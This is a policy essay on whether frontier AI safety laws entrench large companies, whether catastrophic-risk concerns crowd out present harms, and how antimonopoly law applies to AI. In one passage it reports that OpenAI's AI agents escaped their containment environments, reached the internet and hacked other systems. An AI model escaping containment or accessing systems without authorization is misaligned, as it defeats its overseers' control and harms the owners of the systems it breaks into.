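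The best evidence that OpenAI sought regulation to limit competition is still Altman's 2023 request for licensing. Econlib's *Beware Calls for AI Regulation* argues that OpenAI could use licenses to limit the number of competitors instead of continuing to improve ChatGPT. But Altman also asked for small startups to be exempt, and OpenAI later opposed SB 1047. Both facts count against that motive.

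A former congressional staffer suggested a more plausible motive to Wei and colleagues: large companies may want the law to require what they already do. Karpf says much the same of Anthropic, although he believes Amodei's concern about AI is sincere. The Massachusetts proposal fits this pattern. An assessment every four months would add little expense for a company that already has outside evaluators in its offices, but it would require bigger changes from one that doesn't.

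But the competitors in that case are Google and OpenAI, which can easily afford evaluators. A rule that helps one large company against two others does not entrench large companies as a group, unless it also covers the smaller developers trying to catch up. Anthropic's support for the idea would be more convincing if the company also backed a version in which a public authority chose the evaluators and Anthropic's existing arrangements did not count.

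## Do the AI safety laws passed so far favour large companies?

The enacted laws put most of their duties on companies that are already large, which is roughly the opposite of what the critics fear. Some of the detailed provisions are exceptions, and the federal bill now before Congress has more of these than the state laws do.

American frontier AI laws generally apply two tests. The first is whether a model's training took more than 10²⁶ operations (individual computer calculations), which makes it a frontier model. The second is the developer's revenue or spending, which determines whether it owes the full set of duties. California and New York both use this design. Illinois enacted a related law, SB 315, in 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

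The terms below for the proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, come from the bill as introduced (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors. The last column is partly inference, because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used.

| Law | Coverage threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Developers covered in December 2026 |
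|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train the model | Safety protocol, ability to shut the model down, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, 30% for repeat violations | None |
| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | Over 10²⁶ operations; full duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, probably a few others |
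| RAISE Act, New York (as amended; takes effect January 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same, with incident reports due in 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None until January, then much the same group |
| EU AI Act, strictest duties for general-purpose models | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue test | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it, report incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same group and smaller developers such as Mistral |
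| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Over 10²⁶ operations, with higher tiers based on three years' revenue and AI spending | Model and incident reports for all; framework, audit and registration for large developers; a licensed verifier for very large ones | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | None unless it passes |

SB 1047 had no revenue test, so a startup with no customers would have owed the same duties as Google once it spent more than $100 million training a single model. The EU AI Act has no revenue test either, and its compute threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers smaller companies than any other law in the table. It also sets lighter duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy, for general-purpose models below that threshold.

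### The smallest companies covered

Under SB 53, a company that has trained a frontier model but earns less than $500 million a year still has to publish a basic report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. However, the law's civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to developers above that revenue threshold.

The FRONTIER Act covers much smaller companies. It defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. That revenue threshold averages just under $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of California's. Such a company would need a published safety framework, an annual outside audit and a current registration. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending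 over the same period, would also have to hire a verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department.

Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, says it covers only a handful of companies and "not the startups and innovators" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). That fairly describes most startups, since very few spend $1 billion. But a company trying to catch up with OpenAI might well spend that much long before it has many customers.

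Under the revenue test, a startup that has spent $3 billion but sells nothing stays in the lowest tier, however capable its model is. This protects newcomers during their most fragile years, but a stolen or runaway model is just as dangerous whether or not its developer has begun to charge for it.

The bill's deadlines favor incumbents. A developer that already qualifies as large when the bill becomes law would have a year to publish its framework and complete its first audit, while one that qualifies later would have only 90 days. Ninety days is probably manageable, because a company can anticipate crossing the threshold and study the frameworks its rivals have published, but it is hard to see why the smaller company should get the shorter deadline.

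### What compliance costs

The best-known official cost estimate for the EU AI Act covers its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2021 the European Commission listed the tasks these rules required and estimated the labor each would take. It put the cost of compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total, 5% to 9% of the system's price, is not small, but the estimate predates the Act's duties for general-purpose models and can't be applied to them.

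For the frontier laws, we have to rely on a rough calculation. Suppose a company employs 20 people on compliance at $400,000 each and spends another $2 million on outside auditors, for a total of $10 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026).

| Company | Yearly revenue | Assumed compliance cost | Share of revenue |
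|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | $10 million | 0.015% |
| Just above SB 53's revenue threshold | $500 million | $10 million | 2% |
| Just below it | $499 million | $0.5 million | 0.1% |
| Smallest "large" developer under the FRONTIER Act | $17 million | $10 million | about 60% |

The cost for the company just below the threshold assumes that one person, with some legal help, can handle the basic reports. All the compliance costs here are assumptions, but the order of the rows would stay the same even if they were wrong by a factor of three.

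The 60% figure somewhat exaggerates the burden. The same company spends at least $333 million a year on AI development, so compliance would add about 3% to its costs. Its investors are already funding years of losses and would probably fund this too. The extra 3% would make catching up harder, but much less so than the cost of chips does. The 2% burden just above California's threshold may matter more to a profitable company with a specialized product, because it would directly reduce its earnings.

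Flat penalties also weigh more on small companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a violation lasting 30 days could bring a penalty of $30 million, which is about four hours' revenue for Anthropic and nearly two years' revenue for the smallest large developer. The EU caps fines at €15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher, which avoids this problem only for companies with revenue above €500 million. A company with revenue of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it. Courts and regulators can impose far less than the maximum, and a small company that makes an honest mistake could reasonably expect them to.

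### Do the rules help challengers?

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that only it could easily meet. In August 2026 Dario Amodei replied on X that the company tries to design its proposals to slow the leading developers, itself included, and favor smaller ones. He cited the exemptions in SB 53 and SB 1047. He also cited Anthropic's support for tougher government tests on frontier models than on less advanced ones, and for slowing only the best models while others catch up.

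Amodei is mostly right about the exemptions. He says the California bills "completely exempt" companies below a threshold. SB 53 does require basic reports from small frontier developers, but those cost little. He adds that Anthropic objected to SB 1047's lower threshold. If so, Anthropic wanted fewer small companies covered, which counts against the claim that it hopes to burden its rivals with paperwork.

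These laws probably do not help challengers much. A cost of 0.015% of revenue does not slow Anthropic down, and because the cost is fixed, it gives the company no reason to raise its prices. A startup competing with Anthropic under SB 53 is in almost the same position as it would be without the law. Amodei's other two examples could help challengers more, because a leader that has to wait for test results loses time, which is worth far more to it than $10 million. But those are proposals, and they would help challengers only if the leaders had to wait.

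Companies that adapt other developers' models are mostly exempt. California counts only the computing power that a developer itself used, so a startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model (trains it further for a particular purpose) isn't covered. The EU's guidelines generally treat such a company as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The FRONTIER Act is less clear, because it counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning but doesn't plainly say what happens when different companies did them. The sensible reading is that the startup is exempt, but a cautious investor would want written confirmation.

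Open-weight developers have a different problem because they cannot control a model after people download it. The FRONTIER Act treats the release of weights as a possible "substantial modification" that calls for a new risk assessment. This is reasonable because nobody can undo the release, but a company that sells access through its own servers can skip this step. Revenue thresholds partly offset the disadvantage, since a developer that gives its model away usually earns less and so stays exempt for longer, unless it belongs to a large company such as Meta, whose whole revenue counts.

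Revisions have both added and removed revenue thresholds, which exempt smaller companies. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature originally passed covered developers with more than $100 million in total training compute costs, but the amended law uses a threshold of $500 million in revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, from which the federal FRONTIER Act developed, had a revenue threshold even for ordinary "frontier developers." The July bill dropped it, so every company that trains a frontier model would have to publish reports and disclose incidents.

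Once the FRONTIER Act passed, though, officials could only raise its thresholds. They would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, considering cheaper hardware and more efficient training. This protects small developers well against a slow expansion of the law, but it is a poor safeguard against dangerous models that need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, because only Congress could extend the law to them.

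The duties have grown faster than the thresholds have changed. In 2025 the main American laws required disclosure. A year later, the debate was about licensed verifiers and powers to stop a release, and a company exempt from the disclosure rules may not be exempt from these newer ones.

### Letting the government block a release

Amodei proposed such a power in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The essay compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that a qualified third party should test every model above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other risks. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The essay also calls for safeguards against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

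This proposal is much more likely to entrench large companies than SB 53 is. Its threshold is compute alone, so a startup that had just trained its first large model would need to pass the same kind of test as OpenAI, with no older product to sell in the meantime. In the earlier licensing example, the interest during a six-month wait came to five times the compliance budget assumed here. Sacks similarly warned that models would wait in long queues for approval at a "DMV for AI," a reference to the American motor vehicle offices known for slow service.

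Kahn replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The example shows that regulation and competition can coexist. But it is less reassuring about frontier AI, because restaurants are cheap to open and a city can lose a hundred of them without much effect on diners.

Who runs the tests matters too. Amodei's August post also supported a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an AI body like FINRA, the private organization through which American brokerages regulate themselves under federal supervision. It could draw on the companies' expertise. But of everything Amodei has endorsed, this proposal best fits the critics' description, because if the largest developers paid for the body and chose its leaders, they would help decide when their challengers could launch.

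The FRONTIER Act poses less risk to competition. A developer could release a model without permission, and the secretary of commerce could step in only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Large developers would have to register to operate, but they would only need to file a statement about ownership and contacts and pay a fee. This differs from licensing because officials would have no general power to turn a company down.

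Two parts of the emergency power could still hurt smaller companies. An order would normally also cover models that others had made by modifying the suspended one, so a startup could lose its product because of a decision about its supplier. The secretary, a political appointee, would also have the final say and would only have to consult a subordinate, the new AI security official, so a well-connected company might hope for gentler treatment than an unknown one.

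The closest thing to a real case involved a leading company, Anthropic. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to its Fable 5 model. Kahn reports that the British government then began assessing what losing access to American models would cost its economy. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argued that the episode proved such decisions need a transparent and lawful process. That is also a good argument for a statute on competition grounds, because a government that can already interfere informally has more room for favoritism than one bound by deadlines and judicial review.

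### Preemption: the larger prize?

Many progressive critics think federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject, would benefit large AI companies more than any rule that burdened their rivals. State legislatures have passed the main American laws on frontier AI, and have also regulated automated hiring, surveillance and other present harms. If Congress blocked state AI laws and passed little to replace them, the companies would be free of both kinds of regulation. They would also need to lobby one legislature instead of fifty.

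Recent attempts to block state AI laws give the critics good reason to worry. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. By November Republicans were trying again, with language to block enforcement of state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. The White House wants Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to stop states from regulating AI development, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Its proposal would keep general laws against fraud and laws protecting children and consumers. Even Amodei recalled in August that, six months earlier, most of the industry had wanted to preempt all state regulation with no apparent federal approach to replace it.

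States are regulating AI without waiting for Congress. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that they were increasingly doing so six months after President Trump warned them against it.

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years. It could displace the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, among others, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed parts of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). One safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said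 Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would bar states from imposing their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk from frontier models. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and enforce general laws, so most rules on automated hiring should remain in force. State attorneys general could also help enforce the federal law. For the largest developers, the bill would replace three fairly light state laws with a stricter federal one, which is far from the lack of regulation that critics feared in 2025. It would also protect them from any state that later wanted stricter rules in these areas.

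Supporters of preemption usually argue that a patchwork of state laws hurts startups most, because each new law adds a fixed cost. The argument is sound for laws that apply to every business using AI, but the FRONTIER Act would leave those in place. The state laws it would displace exempt small developers from nearly everything, so the savings would go mainly to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others. Meanwhile, a challenger with $100 million in yearly revenue and $400 million in AI spending would go from filing basic reports under California's law to facing audits under the federal bill.

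So the critics are right that preemption is valuable to large companies, but mostly because it frees them from state regulators. Preemption would do little to keep rivals out unless the accompanying federal law covered smaller developers, as this one does.

The bill may not pass. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

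### What the data can show so far

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and New York's law has not taken effect. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their developers until August 2026. SB 1047 never became law. No law in the table has therefore been fully enforceable long enough to affect a company that takes two or three years to raise money, build a team and train a frontier model.

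Existing figures on new models, revenue and market share do not show that entry fell because of these laws, and they could hardly do so yet. Only a dozen or so companies worldwide compete near the frontier, so one bankruptcy or one new Chinese laboratory would change the count more than a modest regulatory effect would. There is also no good comparison group, because a developer in Texas or Beijing that sells in California has to follow California's law too.

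The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on competition among verification organizations, including barriers to entry, but not on competition among developers. The most useful evidence would show how many companies with revenue a little below $500 million have trained a frontier model, how many chose not to, and what they spent on lawyers before deciding. Most of those companies are private, and none of these laws requires them to publish this information.

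## Does attention to catastrophic risk push present harms aside?

The frontier AI laws do little for a job applicant wrongly rejected by software or a warehouse worker pushed too hard by it. Many critics argue that fear of a future catastrophe also diverts attention, money and political effort from people whom AI already harms.

The argument became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's letter called for a six-month pause. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and four of the paper's authors objected within days. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) said the letter focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the ongoing harms. It listed these harms as exploiting workers and stealing data to profit a few companies, the spread of synthetic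 media, and the concentration of power. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

The AI Now Institute writes that in 2023, fears of extinction often "eclipsed" material harms and drew public and political attention away from passing new laws and enforcing existing ones. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) adds that such fears divert funding. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and *Big bang, low bar* replies to that line.

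Unions usually make a different complaint. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, part of a series produced with the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, argues that workers need countervailing power as employers adopt AI. This argument does not depend on catastrophic risk having drawn attention away from present harms, because workers could lack bargaining rights even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

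### What would count as crowding out

Attention to catastrophic risk crowds out work on present harms only if that work gets less than it would have otherwise. A falling share of funding isn't enough. Suppose donors give $50 million a year for present harms and $50 million for catastrophic risk, and a new donor adds $50 million for catastrophic risk. The share for present harms drops from a half to a third, but the work still gets $50 million. If an existing foundation instead moved $10 million from present harms to catastrophic risk, that would be crowding out, even though the sum is much smaller.

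The amount of crowding out also depends on how easily the resource can expand. A person can start worrying about bioweapons without worrying any less about biased hiring, but if a congressional committee has only ten days for hearings, each day it spends on bioweapons is one it can't spend on biased hiring. Crowding out is therefore likely to be smallest in public concern and largest in legislative time, with money and researchers somewhere in between.

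### Public concern

The best evidence is about public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, recruiting 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

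People who had read about existential risks became more convinced that AI could cause them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their rating of AI's ability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the smaller rise was not significant after a correction for the number of tests. Participants generally thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

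One result does suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed significance after correction. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was instead 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for that result, estimated from the p-value, runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a small distraction effect remains possible, but one as large as 0.42 looks unlikely.

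Five headlines are much less exposure than years of news coverage, and the participants answered before the AI incidents of 2026. More recent polls at least show that the two kinds of worry can coexist. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In a Gallup poll, 70% opposed building AI data centers in their area.

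The critics' case is mostly about institutions, so even a perfect survey would not settle it. Survey respondents can give every harm a high score, but a senator who worries equally about both kinds still has to decide which bill gets a hearing, and a foundation answers to its board rather than to average opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction, noting that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

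### Research

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. In a network linking people who had written a paper together, 83.1% of the links joined people in the same category. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields, not much more than the 53% Roytburg and Miller found when they shuffled the category labels at random.

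The two fields produced almost the same amount of work, with 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics. This is mild evidence against the idea that safety has drawn researchers away from ethics. But nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been without the interest in safety, and the choice of sources affects the comparison. Two of the 12 conferences specialize in ethics, and the count excludes preprints and company reports, where a lot of safety research appears.

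The separation between the fields also doesn't show that safety is displacing ethics. If few people move between them, probably few established ethics researchers are leaving for safety. Safety may still attract students who would otherwise have gone into ethics, but co-authorship data can't show this because those students never published an ethics paper.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked instead at how AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other's fields. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, used a language model to classify them, and checked a subset by hand. About 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to the other field. Only 32 papers rejected the other side's framing outright, although ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to do so. The public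 quarrel between the fields barely appears in their research.

The papers' topics give the critics more support. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that algorithmic management appeared almost exclusively in the ethics papers, which also covered labor conditions much more than the safety papers did. A government that took its advice only from safety researchers would hear little about either subject.

### Money

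The claim about money is plausible, since a donor can spend a dollar only once, but it has the least evidence. The AI Now Institute describes philanthropic interest in existential risk as broad, and Reuters noted in 2023 that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. We can't tell from either fact where the money would otherwise have gone, and Elon Musk seems unlikely to have given his to a warehouse workers' union.

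The nearest thing to a funding comparison is *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026), which compares research on algorithmic bias with research on a different speculative subject, whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. It reports similar levels of publication but substantial differences in funding and policy influence, and cautions that this does not show one subject displacing the other. The result is a reason not to judge a field's resources by its number of papers, but it can't be applied to bioweapons or loss of control.

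A proper test would follow the same funders over time. If foundations cut their grants on bias or working conditions when they began to fund safety, the critics would have a strong case. If most safety money came from new donors, the critics could still fairly object to those donors' priorities, but their case would be much weaker.

### Bills and laws

The critics' best example of lost political attention is probably the AI safety summit that Rishi Sunak's government held in Britain in November 2023. Existential risk dominated the summit's limited time. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, argued in a speech on the sidelines that threats already causing harm "also demand our action."

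In lawmaking, attention to catastrophic risk does not seem to have pushed present harms aside. The AI Now Institute itself lists defeats for both causes, and mostly blames a broader campaign against regulation. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which the institute had praised for its controls on the government's own use of AI. The European Commission withdrew its AI Liability Directive, a proposal on responsibility for harm that AI causes. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk. If catastrophic risk had been crowding out present harms, one would expect the catastrophic-risk bills to pass while the others stalled.

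| Measure | Main concern | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order on AI | Both | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Both | Taking effect in stages |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Mostly present harms | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| SB 1047, California | Catastrophic risk | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Enacted in 2025 and 2026 |
| State rules on automated hiring and surveillance | Present harms | Some enacted |
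| Ballot measures restricting data centers, November 2026 | Present harms | 46 of 47 passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk | Pending in Congress |

The table covers only selected measures and gives a modest disclosure law the same weight as a major European statute. Still, neither cause has a clear lead. The states have acted on both, and Congress has passed no major law on either. The data center votes that Giella reports show strong support for action on a local, immediate concern at a time when talk of extinction was widespread. But voters decided those measures directly, so the measures did not have to compete for a committee's time.

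The history of particular committees could still prove the critics right. If a committee dropped a hearing on a workplace surveillance bill to make time for a frontier AI bill, that would be crowding out, but totals of enacted laws would not show it.

### Do the two causes need the same laws?

Safety advocates reply that much of the conflict is unnecessary because the same laws can serve both causes. Engineers need the same protection from dismissal whether they report that a company hid evidence of racial bias or a dangerous test result. Liability can make a developer pay for a wrongful arrest or a cyberattack. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields work on audits, risk assessment, transparency and better governance. Gebru and colleagues wanted companies to document their models and answer for what their products do, and they agreed with the pause letter's call for watermarks on synthetic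 media.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make a catastrophe more likely. A flood of false information, for example, could leave a country less able to respond to a pandemic. On this view, someone who cared only about extinction would still have reason to address many of the critics' concerns.

Safety advocates also deny that catastrophic risk is a fantasy, and events since 2023 have strengthened their position. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI escaped the environments meant to contain them, reached the internet and hacked into another company's platform, and OpenAI did not notice for days. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes this incident and several others, including unauthorized access to an Australian government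 health database. These incidents fall far short of mass death, but they are evidence that developers can lose control of their models, and they are also present harms to the owners of the hacked systems.

The line between catastrophic risks and present harms was never very clear. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract from more immediate issues, which it said included cyberattacks and terrorist content.

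The critics have a good answer to the point about shared remedies. A shared method may still have a narrow purpose. An audit under the FRONTIER Act would examine catastrophic risk, not whether hiring software rejects disabled applicants or whether a scheduling program gives drivers time to eat. Even an excellent audit of a workplace system would not let the workers bargain over its use. Nor would a safety test reduce a company's dominance, which is a job for competition law.

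This is a convincing argument for more laws but a weaker one against catastrophic-risk laws, because repealing SB 53 would not give any worker a right to bargain.

### The alliances of 2026

In November 2026, progressive groups went to court over catastrophic risk. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, joined the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks in its headline.

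The plaintiffs are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, but their grounds are danger to public health and interference with property such as computer systems, not market power. Much of their evidence comes from the defendants. In the complaint, they summarize the companies' own warnings, write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," and quote Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk on how badly AI could go. Gebru and colleagues treated similar warnings in 2023 as hype that served the industry, whereas the plaintiffs use them as admissions against it.

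The plaintiffs also claim that they have had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of AI. That is a direct report of displacement, and it comes from groups that work on consumer protection and online safety. They blame the companies for it, though, not the people raising the alarm. (They also had a legal reason to make the claim, since a private plaintiff under this law must show a loss of its own.)

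If the court granted the request, the order would bind five of the leading developers and leave smaller and foreign rivals free to continue. The remedy may have other problems, but it would not entrench the leaders.

Bernie Sanders, the most prominent progressive in the Senate, has combined the two causes more fully. In August 2026 he asked Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg to pause development, quoting their own safety pledges (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*). His case in *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) centered on the escape of OpenAI's agents. He also said that humanity's future could not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" (quoted in Walker, 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*).

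When Amodei called for a slowdown that September, lawmakers responded by demanding liability laws and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026). Later that month, Sanders introduced a bill with Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill.

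The pause would mainly affect the leading AI companies. Afterward, advanced systems would need federal approval before release. Two leading progressives are thus proposing licensing, the kind of rule that carries the greatest risk of protecting established companies.

Sanders has not dropped the older concerns. In June he proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to finance a public wealth fund. In his Senate speech after the midterm elections, he spoke of jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being as well as the future of humanity. When Amodei proposed his own legislation to slow AI development, Sanders and Casar pressed for their stricter bill, and safety experts also criticized Amodei's plan, warning that it would still allow dangerous progress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

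The alliance has clear limits. Wimbish and Dayen, for example, accused congressional Democrats of hysterics about saving the world from AI. The Sanders–Casar bill has little chance of passing soon.

### Where the unions stand

American unions have no common position on AI. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, called it the greatest threat to jobs in a very long time, according to *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026), an analysis in the Swedish labor magazine Arbetsvärlden. Hsu and Martin (2026), in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, reported that the building trades are benefiting from the data center boom, while other unions concentrate on protections for workers. Some union leaders who have embraced AI face opposition from their members, according to Arria (2026), in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*.

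The American Federation of Teachers has moved closest to the safety advocates. Its president, Randi Weingarten, said in a statement quoted in VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction". On December 1, in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, Weingarten (2026) called for an immediate pause on frontier systems that pose potentially catastrophic risks until independently verified safeguards are in place, and for a ban on AI systems improving themselves. In the same statement she criticized the race to build AI for disregarding workers' economic security, so for her, concern about catastrophic risk and concern about workers support each other.

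Most unions have not followed the teachers' union. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, observes that many see reasons to back the industry, even though its executives predict huge job losses. Electricians and construction workers could lose some of their data center jobs in a long pause, so their unions have a good reason to oppose what the teachers' union wants.

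## What would antimonopoly law do about AI?

Antimonopoly lawyers want to change who may own what in the AI industry and the terms on which its companies must deal with one another. Safety laws, including the licensing regime that Sanders and Casar propose, do little to change either.

### From consumer welfare to concentrated power

American courts mostly judge companies by whether their conduct harms consumers, for example through higher prices or worse products. The Supreme Court endorsed this consumer welfare standard in 1979. *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett 2026) emphasizes that the standard protects competition, not particular competitors or an ideal market structure. A merger that ruins small suppliers can therefore be lawful if it does not harm consumers.

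The antimonopoly approach goes back to Louis Brandeis, a lawyer and later Supreme Court justice who thought concentrated financial power threatened democracy. On this view, a company can be too powerful even if its customers are happy. According to an American Bar Association article, Brandeis's modern followers also want to protect small businesses, farmers and workers from exploitation, and to prevent oligarchy in politics. Brandeis also distrusted big government and voted to strike down parts of the New Deal, which is in tension with the strong agencies his followers would need to regulate AI.

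The movement's best-known article, *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (Khan, 2017), argues that a test based mainly on current prices would miss the danger Amazon posed. Amazon had kept prices low for years while other sellers came to depend on it, and it could use the data it collected on those sellers to compete against them. Lina Khan considered either restoring older, stricter antitrust principles or accepting Amazon's dominance but imposing the duties of a common carrier, such as a railroad, which must serve everyone on fair terms.

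*The Flawed Analysis Underlying Calls for Antitrust Reform* reviews Amazon's conduct in e-books, diapers and logistics and argues that Khan never showed it was anticompetitive. Even if that is right about Amazon, the worry about judging competition by prices also applies to AI, because a free chatbot does very well on a price test regardless of what its owner does once its competitors are gone.

### Narechania and Sitaraman's argument

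Narechania and Sitaraman start from the usual four levels of the AI supply chain but divide the model level into data, the models trained on it, and the means of access, such as download sites and the interfaces that let other companies' software use a model.

They then describe how a company at one level can gain power over the next. A customer that leaves a cloud provider may have to pay a fee to take its data out, and its engineers must learn a new system. Some businesses said that even a 20% discount would not persuade them to switch. Cloud and model companies can also copy the products their customers build. Investors who expect this may refuse to fund a startup, so concentration in chips and clouds can reduce innovation in applications.

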